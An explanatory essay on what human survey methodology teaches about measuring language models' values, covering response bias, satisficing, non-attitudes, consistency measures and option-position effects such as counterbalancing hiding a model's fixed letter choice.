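# What human survey methodology teaches about measuring the values of language models

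## How surveys measure people, and how the same questions are put to a model

Survey methodology is the study of how to learn about people by asking them questions, and of how the answers go wrong. Pollsters and social scientists developed it over about a century, often by experimentally giving two random halves of a sample slightly different versions of the same question. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what values the models express. Many of the questions come from surveys written for people, such as the World Values Survey and the polls of the Pew Research Center in the United States. A review of this work by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, found that different ways of prompting a model,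 or of extracting its answer, lead to inconsistent results.

Survey researchers know that problem well, and their terms help describe it. A respondent is whoever or whatever answers. An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire. An attitude is a lasting evaluation that exists before anyone asks the question and that shapes the answer.

### An answer as attitude, bias and noise

The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in *The total survey error framework*, attributes survey errors to whom researchers talk to and what they learn from those conversations. A researcher who questions one model about itself is not using a sample to represent a population, so nearly all the errors come from the second source, measurement.

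Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement by questionnaire, treats an observed answer as a true score plus an error. Repke and Felderer (2025), in *The Relationship Between Measurement Error, Representation Bias, Language, and Country*, split the error further. One part is random: a slip of the pen, a misheard word. The other part is systematic and comes from the design of the item, such as its wording or its answer scale. Survey researchers call a pull of this second kind a response bias. So:

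answer = attitude + bias + noise

Suppose a person's attitude to a planned railway line is 40 on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour), and the wording of the question raises every answer by 10 points. The person answers five times, with random noise of +8, −6, −3, +5 and −4, so the recorded answers are 58, 44, 47, 55 and 46. Their average is 50, which is still 10 points too high because averaging removes the noise but not the bias. The noise cancels exactly only because the numbers are invented; real noise would rarely do so.

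If answers have bias b and noise with standard deviation σ, and the noise is independent from one answer to the next, the expected squared error of an average of n answers is b² + σ²/n. With b = 10 and σ = 6, that is 136 for a single answer and 100.4 for a hundred. Further answers shrink only the second term. This matters for models because a researcher can collect ten thousand answers from one in an afternoon and get a very precise but biased estimate. To expose the bias, the researcher has to change the question, for instance by adding a version that pushes answers in the opposite direction.

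The size of the bias depends on the combination of item and respondent, so researchers cannot look it up in a table and subtract it. Repke and Felderer used experiments from the European Social Survey that asked people several related questions, each in several formats, which lets a statistician separate the variation due to the topic from the variation due to the format. They had 1,452 estimates for 93 items in 24 countries. The same item could have a small systematic error in one country and language and a large one in another. For a typical item, the spread between groups was about half the size of the average error. A correction that works in one country can fail in another, so there is little reason to expect it to work for a language model.

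### How people arrive at an answer

The most widely used account of where bias and noise come from has four steps. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, assume that attitudes are networks of beliefs, feelings, images and remembered experiences in long-term memory. They and Lance Rips later extended the account into a book, *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000).

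1. **Understand.** The respondent works out what the question is about and which stored attitude it touches.
2. **Retrieve.** Some of the relevant beliefs and feelings come to mind. An item on abortion as a means of birth control may call up one set, and an item on abortion when the mother's life is in danger another.
3. **Judge.** The respondent forms an overall view from what has come to mind. Sometimes this takes no work. Someone who recalls the belief that abortion is murder can reject the statement "Abortion is not taking a life" at once. In most cases the respondent has to place each belief as favourable or unfavourable, give it a weight and combine the lot, perhaps by something like averaging.
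4. **Report.** The respondent fits the judgment to one of the options on offer, and may edit it first, for consistency with earlier answers or for the impression it will make.

Much of the noise enters at retrieval. People recall only a sample of what they believe about an issue, and the sample favours whatever is most accessible at that moment, which need not be what matters most to them. Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude that even a perfectly stable attitude can produce unreliable answers. Reporting adds more noise. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) points out that a person whose view lies close to the border between "very negative" and "slightly negative" is likely to tick one box today and the other next month. Two different answers to the same item are therefore weak evidence that a person has no attitude, although people also answer questions on which they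 have no settled view (survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes).

The four steps describe a respondent who makes the effort, which many do not. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, calls the full effort optimizing and the alternative satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and judgment and picks an answer that will look reasonable, using a cue in the wording if there is one and choosing arbitrarily otherwise. Typical shortcuts are taking the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever the statement asserts, choosing the neutral midpoint or "don't know", and picking at random. In terms of the formula above, picking at random produces noise and the other shortcuts produce bias.

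Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, a respondent with less ability or practice in thinking about the topic, and low motivation. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts satisficing as a useful supplement to the four steps, which had neglected motivation. The theory explains a pattern in people's answers by fatigue and the effort of thinking, but a language model may show the same pattern for an entirely different reason. The remedy may still work on the model, but we can't infer that from its success with tired people.

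### Four classic faults

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree or say yes regardless of the content of the statement or question. For example, a person might agree with both "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Krosnick reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two figures would match if people answered based on content alone.

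In socially desirable responding, people answer so as to look good instead of describing themselves accurately. For example, someone who drinks every evening might tell an interviewer "once or twice a week". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says that people understate their alcohol use and overstate their church attendance, and do so more with an interviewer than when they fill in the form alone. It is hard to prove that a false answer was meant to look good. Krosnick describes evidence that bad memory partly explains why many people claim to have voted when they had not, since a warning about memory confusion reduced the false claims. Survey researchers had long attributed these claims to vanity.

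Earlier questions can also change later answers. In December 2008 Pew asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Of those who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% were dissatisfied, compared with 78% of those who had not been asked to rate it first. In the four-step account, such order effects can arise at any step. An earlier question may suggest what the next one is about, bring certain beliefs to mind, set a standard of comparison or create pressure to be consistent.

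The last fault is a gap between stated preference, which is what respondents say they prefer when the answer has no consequences, and revealed preference, which an observer infers from their actual choices. For example, a shopper tells a pollster that animal welfare matters more than price, then buys the cheapest eggs every week. Rewording the question cannot reveal this gap, because someone also has to observe what the shopper buys. Even then, it is not obvious which preference better measures the shopper's attitude, since the shopper may care about hens but be short of money.

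### How a model answers an item

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a survey question with another survey question. Developers then train it on requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and usually also reward answers that human raters like, until it replies as a helpful assistant. This second stage shapes how a model handles questions about values, so a base model and its tuned version count as two respondents. For the same reason, the respondent in a model survey is one fixed combination of model version, system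 prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), settings and way of access.

To survey a model, a researcher sends it a prompt containing the item, the answer options and usually an instruction about format, such as "reply with one letter only". The researcher can then either record the model's written answers to many repeats of the same prompt or read the probabilities of the next token directly. Suppose that after the prompt the token "A" (agree) has probability 0.54, "B" (disagree) has 0.36, and the remaining 0.10 is spread over tokens that begin other replies. Counting only the two options gives 60% agreement. A hundred sampled answers would give roughly the same figure, with a standard error of about five points, if the first token determines the answer.

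A model often does not begin its reply with the answer. It may begin with "My answer is", in which case the first-token probabilities reveal little about its choice. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer out of ten openly available models, using 32 million simulated answers. It tested whether a model's answer stayed the same when the options appeared as full text or letters, and in the original or reversed order. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between layouts was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.74 when the software forced the model to write one valid option, and 0.76 when the model replied freely and then classified its own reply. These models were predicting particular people's answers, but comparing layouts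 needs no human data, and the results give a good reason to distrust first-token readings in general.

Many recent commercial models don't give researchers token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message saying that these probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Even when researchers can get the probabilities, they describe only the answer that follows one particular chain of reasoning, so researchers have to run the whole process repeatedly to see how the answers vary.

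Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the program draws tokens. The program gives each token i a raw score z_i and converts it to a probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely, and at zero the program always picks it. The 60–40 split from the example becomes about 69–31 at T = 0.5 and 100–0 at zero. A researcher who asks a hundred times at temperature zero therefore gets a hundred answers that are all or nearly all the same. The setting produces this agreement, which looks like firm conviction, and does not affect the bias.

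Noise in a person's answers comes from memory and attention, while much of the noise in a model's answers can be adjusted by the experimenter if the provider allows it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default, and that Opus 5 reasons before answering by default. Researchers can only sample such models repeatedly at the default temperature, so any comparison with an older study run at temperature zero mixes a change of model with a change of setting.

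The researcher also decides what context the model receives with each item. A request to a chat model contains a list of the messages in the conversation so far (OpenAI, *Create chat completion*). If the list holds only the current item, the context is fresh and no earlier question can influence the answer. Pollsters cannot do the same with people, who cannot forget the previous question on request. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish this single-item presentation from two kinds of shared context: a sequential one, where the items follow one another in the same conversation, and a battery, where the model receives all the items at once and answers them in one reply. They put 16 questions about feelings toward social groups to ten models, in the roles of 7,530 real survey participants. The presentation made little difference to how well the models predicted individuals'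 answers, but it clearly changed the distribution of answers within groups.

### Measuring a model and simulating a population

The last two experiments had models imitate people, which is a different task from giving their own values. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Large language models and surveys* distinguishes using surveys to learn which opinions and values a model represents from using them to test how well it predicts human answers. To predict human answers, the prompt in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a participant in an experiment and requests a prediction of "this participant's response". Other studies use a persona, which *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) defines as a role play in which the model responds as if it were a human with certain traits. To study the model itself, researchers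 leave out both the participant and the persona.

Success also means different things in the two tasks. A simulation is judged by how closely it matches the answers that real people gave. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the answers of personas played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol differed from those of the real population by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1 mini. None of the six models got the direction of the differences between demographic groups right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons. These are serious failures for anyone who hopes to replace a poll, but they don't show what GPT-6 Sol would answer in its own name, or whether it would answer consistently.

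Nobody knows the true scores for a model's own values. Many studies compare a model's answers with those of a population, but a difference from the average American is a finding about the model rather than a measurement error. Researchers have to detect error in other ways, mainly by checking whether answers change when only the form of the question changes.

Simulation studies provide evidence about how the form of a survey affects a model's answers, but their practical advice does not always apply to measuring the model's own values. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default for long persona prompts, partly because it takes little compute and partly because it brought the answers of most of the larger models closer to human ones. Closeness to human answers is not an advantage when the aim is to measure the model, and in a battery each question can affect the answer to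 the next. Ahnert and colleagues got the most lifelike distributions by having the model state a probability for each option. In a simulation, those probabilities predict a person's answer, but when the question is about the model's own values, they predict the model's own answer, and researchers would still have to check them against the answers it actually gives.

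## Deciding what the answers are supposed to measure

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 fresh conversations to the question "Should euthanasia be legal?" The figure could estimate how likely this assistant is to say yes to that exact wording. It could also estimate the assistant's support for legal euthanasia however the question is phrased, or a leaning the model acquired in training that would show under any instructions. A researcher who has not chosen between these quantities cannot say what would count as an error. Survey researchers have a similar problem with people, and since the 1960s they have argued about whether an answer reports anything that existed before the question.

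### What a person's answer reports

The argument began with a panel study, in which interviewers put the same questions to the same people several times. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used interviews with American voters that were held about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their position.

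The first interview predicted voters' answers in the third as well as the second interview did. If voters had been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart. Converse concluded that the public divides into a hard core whose opinions never change and a remainder whose answers are random. These random answers are called non-attitudes. Converse's model fitted almost perfectly on the question of government or private enterprise in housing and electrical power, and somewhat less well on other issues.

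If a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss a coin each time, the share who give the same answer twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If 13 in 20 people do so, s is 0.3. After three interviews, a quarter of the coin-tossers have still given the same answer every time. They make up 17.5% of the sample and look just as stable as the 30% with fixed opinions. The researcher can therefore estimate how many people are guessing, but can't tell which of the people with consistent answers are doing so.

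Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, kept the idea that people report stored attitudes. Achen estimated how vague the questions and answer categories were, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data to that vagueness. The formula of attitude plus bias plus noise is based on this account. Converse had already offered a reply, which was that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same item, so the item was evidently clear enough for them. Achen, however, found only slight differences among voters in how well they understood the questions.

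Neither side explained how respondents arrive at their answers. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have a mixture of considerations on most issues, or reasons to favour one side or the other, rather than a single attitude. In this theory, as in the four-step account, people average whatever comes to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind more easily. Zaller and Feldman add that most people hold considerations that point in opposite directions, so their answers can go either way. In May, one respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

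To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey in which half the respondents had to talk about an issue before answering. On each of three issues, about three quarters of this group showed some sign of conflict. The other half explained their thoughts just after answering, and the direction of their remarks correlated with their answers at 0.7 or more, though they may have been justifying what they had just said. Remarks made before the answer correlated at only about 0.4. Zaller and Feldman attributed the difference largely to errors in recording the answers.

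Psychologists reached a similar view from experiments on choice. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews a study in a Las Vegas casino in which gamblers considered two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose each bet about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer one asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas in a direct choice they give more weight to the probabilities. If two equivalent ways of asking rank the bets in opposite orders, it is hard to say which bet the gambler "really" preferred. Slovic argues that people often construct the preference as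 they respond.

The economist Charles Plott disagreed. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarises it as the view that people have coherent preferences, but biases distort their choices in unfamiliar tasks, and they find out what they want through practice and sufficient incentives. The evidence is mixed. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated the casino reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Sugden and colleagues gave people repeated, paid experience of other choice tasks and found that the anomalies often persisted. Even where penalties produce consistency, participants may have learned to be consistent without uncovering a preference they already had.

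More than sixty years after Converse, researchers still disagree about why survey answers are unstable. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated identical two-option questions within the same survey, with only a few other questions in between, so almost nothing could have changed. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. Rewriting four standard election-survey questions to follow best practice did not significantly reduce the rate. Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is randomness in how people respond, which would remain even if the questions were clear and people knew what they thought.

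Very different populations could produce a 23% rate of change. It would occur if 46% of people tossed a coin and the rest always gave the same answer, or if everyone had a favoured answer and gave it 87% of the time. Two interviews per person aren't enough to tell these cases apart. With a model, the researcher can ask the same question a thousand times, starting fresh each time, and estimate the probability directly.

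### Choosing the respondent

Before asking a question a thousand times, the researcher has to decide what the answers will describe. One candidate is the weights, the numbers learned in training that the program uses to compute every answer. Another is the default assistant, which users meet when nobody has added special instructions. A third is a persona that the system prompt asks for, such as a devout Catholic bishop. The same weights may produce answers that support euthanasia from the default assistant and answers that oppose it from the bishop. These answers don't contradict each other, because they describe different characters.

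A company that wants to know what its customers will read should test the assistant with the company's own system prompt. To make a claim about the model's weights, a researcher needs answers under many system prompts and personas, and a tendency that persists across all of them. If no tendency persists on a given topic, the researcher can describe the assistant's attitude but has no grounds for attributing one to the underlying model. Studies of the default assistant often report their results as the values of "the model", which suggests a broader claim than their evidence supports.

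Whichever respondent the researcher picks, repeated sampling measures how likely that one respondent is to give each answer. A pollster who asks 100 randomly chosen voters whether they support euthanasia and hears 70 yeses learns that roughly 70% of voters say yes, and the spread reflects differences between voters. When a model says yes in 70 of 100 samples, the researcher can only estimate the probability that it says yes to this prompt at this temperature. This is like asking a single person 100 times and wiping their memory after each answer, so the 30 noes don't represent a minority that opposes euthanasia. Part of the spread also comes from the researcher's choice of temperature, which stretches or compresses the split.

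The usual margin of error is also misleading here, because it covers only repeats of the same prompt. Suppose a researcher wants the average agreement across all reasonable wordings of a question. With k wordings and n answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

variance = B/k + W/(kn)

where B is the variance of the agreement rate between wordings and W is the average variance of single answers within a wording. Take a true average of 60%, with agreement rates that vary by a standard deviation of 20 points from wording to wording, so that B is 0.04 and W is 0.20. A hundred answers to one wording have a standard error of about 20 points. Five answers to each of 20 wordings cost the same and have a standard error of about 6.

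### What the accounts mean for a model

A model has a stored attitude in the survey sense only if something in its weights shapes its answers to many different questions on the same matter. It is not enough that the weights are fixed before the question arrives, since that is also true of a model that always picks option A.

Zaller and Feldman's account has a fairly close parallel in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning in one run may mention personal autonomy, and in another the pressure on elderly patients, and the answers may differ accordingly. A researcher could collect the reasoning from many runs and test whether the considerations in it predict the answers, as Zaller and Feldman did with people's remarks. The same caution applies, because the written reasons may not be what produced the answer.

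Non-attitudes are harder to recognise in a model than in a person. Converse found them in people whose answers changed when they were asked the same question again, but a model can answer consistently without having an attitude. Almost any model repeats its answer at temperature zero, and some put nearly all the probability on one answer even at ordinary settings, so consistency alone is weak evidence of an attitude.

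Plott's hypothesis is the hardest to apply to language models. Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so the model gets no practice from one conversation to the next. Further training would change the weights, but training rewards particular answers, so a model that became consistent this way might have acquired the preference from the training itself. A researcher can still have the model work through examples within one conversation, then check whether its answers become stable and whether different examples lead to the same answers.

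### Checking for a stable attitude

If repeating a question is too weak a check, the researcher has to vary it. They can paraphrase it, translate it, or ask a related question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal instead of whether it is morally acceptable. A respondent with an attitude to euthanasia should give much the same answer to paraphrases and translations. Answers to related questions can differ more, since someone can consistently think an act wrong and still want it to be legal.

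In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran these checks on models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and had human readers check their quality. For comparison, 165 people answered some of the English questions about the United States.

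Their measure compares whole probability distributions. For two distributions P and Q with the average M, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log[P(i)/M(i)], summed over the answer options, is a standard measure of how far M departs from P. To compare several wordings at once, Moore and colleagues found the distribution closest to all of them and averaged the distances from it. A score of 0 means identical distributions. With two options the maximum is about 0.46, when the model flips from certain support to certain opposition.

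On related questions about one topic, mean inconsistency was 0.29 for people, 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.12 for Llama 3's base version. The larger models were also relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, but somewhat less consistent when they wrote free text than when they picked an option. The tuned models, like the people, were much more consistent on some topics than on others. Llama 3's inconsistency was 0 on women's rights and about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia, while its base version scored about 0.1 and 0.2.

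Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are about as consistent as people or more so, but the comparison favours the models because, on multiple-choice questions, it uses the models' probabilities, whereas each person had to pick an answer. If a model moves from 60% yes on one wording to 40% on another, its inconsistency score is small. A person with the same leanings will often say yes once and no once, and then gets the maximum score. The measure also gives a perfect 0 to a respondent that is split 50–50 on every question, which Converse would have called a non-attitude. A low score should therefore be reported with a second figure that shows how far the answers lean to one side. Moore and colleagues also took the probabilities from the option letters, and in the experiments by Ahnert and colleagues, this kind of reading changed most with the layout.

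Newer work has focused more on the answer options than on the wording. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values, and every model did so in about half of the comparisons or more. This casts doubt on consistency scores from formats that force a choice, because the format may produce some of the consistency.

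In letters that Sugden published, Kahneman suggests a further check: showing people their two conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by. He had observed informally that in some problems most people readily disowned one of the answers, while in others they had no idea which to keep. He took the second reaction to mean that there was no preference to find. With a model, the researcher would have to show the answers in both orders, since the model might just endorse whichever came last.

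### The people whose ratings train the models

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the human ratings developers use to train assistants are non-attitudes. They argue that developers should find out whether a rating reflects a preference before deciding how to combine ratings from different people.

They searched two public collections of ratings, both on a scale up to 100, for cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version at 0.

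Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and reply were identical but the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these inconsistent cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. A case counted as a non-attitude if the material, such as a greeting, gave no plausible basis for a preference. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the classifiers' judgment, and a careless click on "Hello" would also be classified as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

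In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the highly inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

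The ratings are a reason not to assume that the finished model's answers reproduce attitudes that people held. The answers may still be stable, because training on many noisy ratings can produce a steady average. A model may therefore have a clear tendency on a question where few of the raters had one.

### Letting the respondent have no opinion

A researcher can offer "don't know" or "no opinion" as an answer instead of inferring non-attitudes from inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues, citing Krosnick's 1999 review, note that adding such an option to a survey of people greatly changes the distribution of answers. A poll that leaves it out may report a divided public when many people have not thought about the matter.

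A no-opinion option does not reliably separate people who have an attitude from people who don't. Zaller and Feldman reproduce two questions from a 1980 panel, on relations with Russia and on government services, that ended with the words "or haven't you thought about this?" Even with that option, only about half the respondents gave the same answer six months later. Of the 9% who chose the no-opinion answer on Russia in January, fewer than half chose it again in June. Of the 17% who chose it on government services, only about a third did. The option can also attract people who do have a view, since "don't know" is one of the shortcuts that Krosnick describes for respondents who want to save effort.

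A model's "no opinion" is ambiguous in a different way. It may mean that the model has no consistent leaning, or that its developer trained it to stay neutral on contested subjects while its leaning still affects what it writes elsewhere. Researchers can address this with the pollsters' split ballot, offering a "no opinion" option in a random half of the conversations and reporting the results for both halves. If the model chooses "no opinion" when it can, and its answers without that option split evenly or change with the wording, there is little sign of an attitude. If its answers lean the same way across many wordings whenever it has to choose, it has a tendency worth measuring, even if it chooses "no opinion" when that is offered.

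### What a remedy has to assume

Some remedies in survey methodology require only that the respondent have a repeatable tendency, meaning a stable probability of answering one way across a stated range of wordings and settings. Such a tendency can exist whether the respondent retrieves the answer or constructs it on the spot. One of these remedies is to show the options in both orders and average the results. If position shifts the answers equally far in opposite directions in the two orders, the average is closer to the tendency than either result alone.

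Other remedies exist because people conceal things. A shoplifter knows about the thefts before the interview and can deny them, so a technique that protects the shoplifter's privacy can bring out a more truthful answer. This works only if the respondent is withholding an answer. If the respondent has no answer to withhold, the technique may still change the results, but that change is another effect of the question's form, and the new answer is no truer than the old. Researchers therefore have to ask whether each remedy requires an attitude that exists before the question and that the respondent can hide, or only a repeatable tendency.

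## Separating the choice from the position and label of the options

People tend to favour the first options in a list they read themselves, which survey researchers call primacy, and the last options in a list an interviewer reads aloud, which they call recency. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) links both effects to satisficing. A reader in a hurry stops at the first acceptable option, while a listener remembers the last one best. The effects in people are generally modest, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026).

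To reduce the bias from an option's position, pollsters either shuffle the options at random for each respondent or use counterbalancing, which presents each order equally often. Shuffling an ordered scale, such as "very important" to "not at all important", would confuse people, so half the sample sees the scale forwards and half sees it backwards.

Suppose a tenth of voters tick whichever of two candidates comes first, and 60% of the others prefer candidate X. X gets 64% when listed first and 54% when listed second, and the average is 59%. More generally, if a share s of respondents answer by position and a share p of the rest prefer X, the counterbalanced result is

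(1 − s)p + s/2

Counterbalancing cancels the advantage of coming first, but respondents who answer by position still pull the result towards 50%. In a poll of people, this effect is usually small because few people answer by position. A single language model may do so every time, in which case the result is 50% whatever the question.

### Models that follow the letter or the place

*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes an extreme early case. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, for its political orientation in 1,030 separate runs. When the scale ended with "strongly conservative", the model chose that answer in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the scale, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs. Using only one order would have given a very consistent but misleading result.

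Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for such effects in 43 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on matters such as sex, health insurance and income. For each question, they measured the probability that a model gave each option letter under every possible order of the answers, or under a large sample of orders when there were too many to test. An unbiased model choosing among k options would pick the letter A with an average probability of 1/k. Every model deviated substantially from this value, which the paper calls "A-bias". The bias remained when they moved the letter A to other places in the list, so the label had an effect separate from position.

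They then averaged over the orders to see what remained. Their measure was normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i) / log k

which is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1 if all options get the same. Base models scored close to 1 on every question. Census respondents split almost evenly on sex, while most of them answered "no" when asked about giving birth in the past year, but the base models' answers were nearly uniform on both. Tuned models varied more from question to question. Even so, the answers of GPT-4, which came closest to the human ones, were nearer to the census than to a uniform spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

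A model has no sex, income or health insurance, so it is reasonable for its answers to questions about them to be evenly spread. Those answers are weak evidence about how it would answer questions of value, on which it might have a leaning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also extended part of the analysis to large opinion surveys, where models appeared most "aligned" with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. A model that answers almost at random will therefore look as if it shares the views of a divided population.

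A model's answers may change after almost any edit, so a change after reordering is not enough to show a position bias. Tjuatja and colleagues compared edits known to bias people, such as a new option order, with edits that people ignore. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, they found that models' answers changed significantly even after typos and random changes of letters. Researchers therefore need a meaningless edit as a control to see how much of the change comes from the order itself.

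Rupprecht and colleagues ran both kinds of edit on 62 items from the World Values Survey. They put each item to nine models in its original form and with ten alterations, 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. When they reversed the options, each option kept its number, so "1 = Very important" moved to the end of the list. Any change in the answers therefore came from the option's position, not its label. All nine models chose the option more often when it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, although a twentyfold increase can start from a very low level.

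Larger models answered more consistently. When the order of the options was reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the items and Llama 3.3 70B on 50%, while the smallest Llama model did so on none. Typos also changed the answers, but in eight of the nine models, paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together changed them most.

A model's position bias depends on the options, so measuring it once and subtracting it from later results may not work. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, had models choose between job candidates and between wall colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but they switched at different levels of quality. A correction estimated on attractive options could therefore make the results worse on unattractive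 ones.

### When position hides a preference

Yin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a choice may follow position. The model may be indifferent and use position to break the tie, which is fairly harmless. Or it may prefer one option, but position may override that preference. At temperature zero the two cases look the same, because either way the model picks the same position (say, the first) in both orders, so each option wins half the time.

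A simple model shows why. Let u be the model's leaning towards option X and c its pull towards the first place, both in log-odds. At temperature T, the probability of choosing X is

1 / (1 + exp(−(u + c)/T)) when X comes first
1 / (1 + exp(−(u − c)/T)) when X comes second

With u = 0.4, c = 1 and T = 1, the probabilities of choosing X are 80% and 35%, which average 58%. Without the position effect, X would be chosen 60% of the time, so the average shows the correct direction but slightly understates the leaning. As T approaches zero, the probabilities approach 100% and 0%, which average 50%, so the data no longer show the leaning.

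Yin and colleagues first ask each question at temperature 0 with the options in both orders. If the model picks the same option both times, they call the preference robust. If it picks the same position both times, they repeat the question many times at temperature 1, using each order equally often. A clear majority for one option indicates a fragile preference, and an even split indicates indifference.

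This test has limits. With c = 5 in the example above, the average at temperature 1 is only 50.3%, so a researcher would need several thousand answers to distinguish it from an even split. The test also requires control over the temperature, which some recent models do not allow.

### A neutral score from a model that always answers B

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show how this problem can mislead a study of values. They wrote 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two values, such as fairness and the greatest total benefit, or candour and care. No law or rule settled the choice. They put the dilemmas in Korean to nine models and asked for a single letter as the answer. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the first value as option A and 20 with it as option B.

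For each dilemma, P is the share of answers that chose the first value. The extremity index summarises how strongly a model commits:

extremity = mean over dilemmas of |P − 0.5| × 2

A model that always chooses the same value within each dilemma scores 1, and a model that splits evenly on every dilemma scores 0. A low score does not necessarily mean that the model is neutral or uncommitted.

On the dilemma between fairness and total benefit, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels swapped. It chose fairness 93% of the time, so the dilemma's extremity was 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. B meant total benefit in 20 of those answers and fairness in the other 20, so P was 20/40, or exactly 0.50, and the extremity was 0. A model that weighed the two values and found them equal would get the same score. Won and colleagues call the fixed choice of letter position lock. (In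 their design A always comes first, so the cause could be either the letter or the place.)

The raw letters distinguish the two cases. Let a be the share of A answers when the first value is option A, and b the share of A answers when it is option B. Then

P = 0.5 + (a − b)/2
pull towards A = (a + b)/2 − 0.5

| Respondent | a | b | P | Pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
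| Splits evenly, whatever the labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always chooses the first value | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

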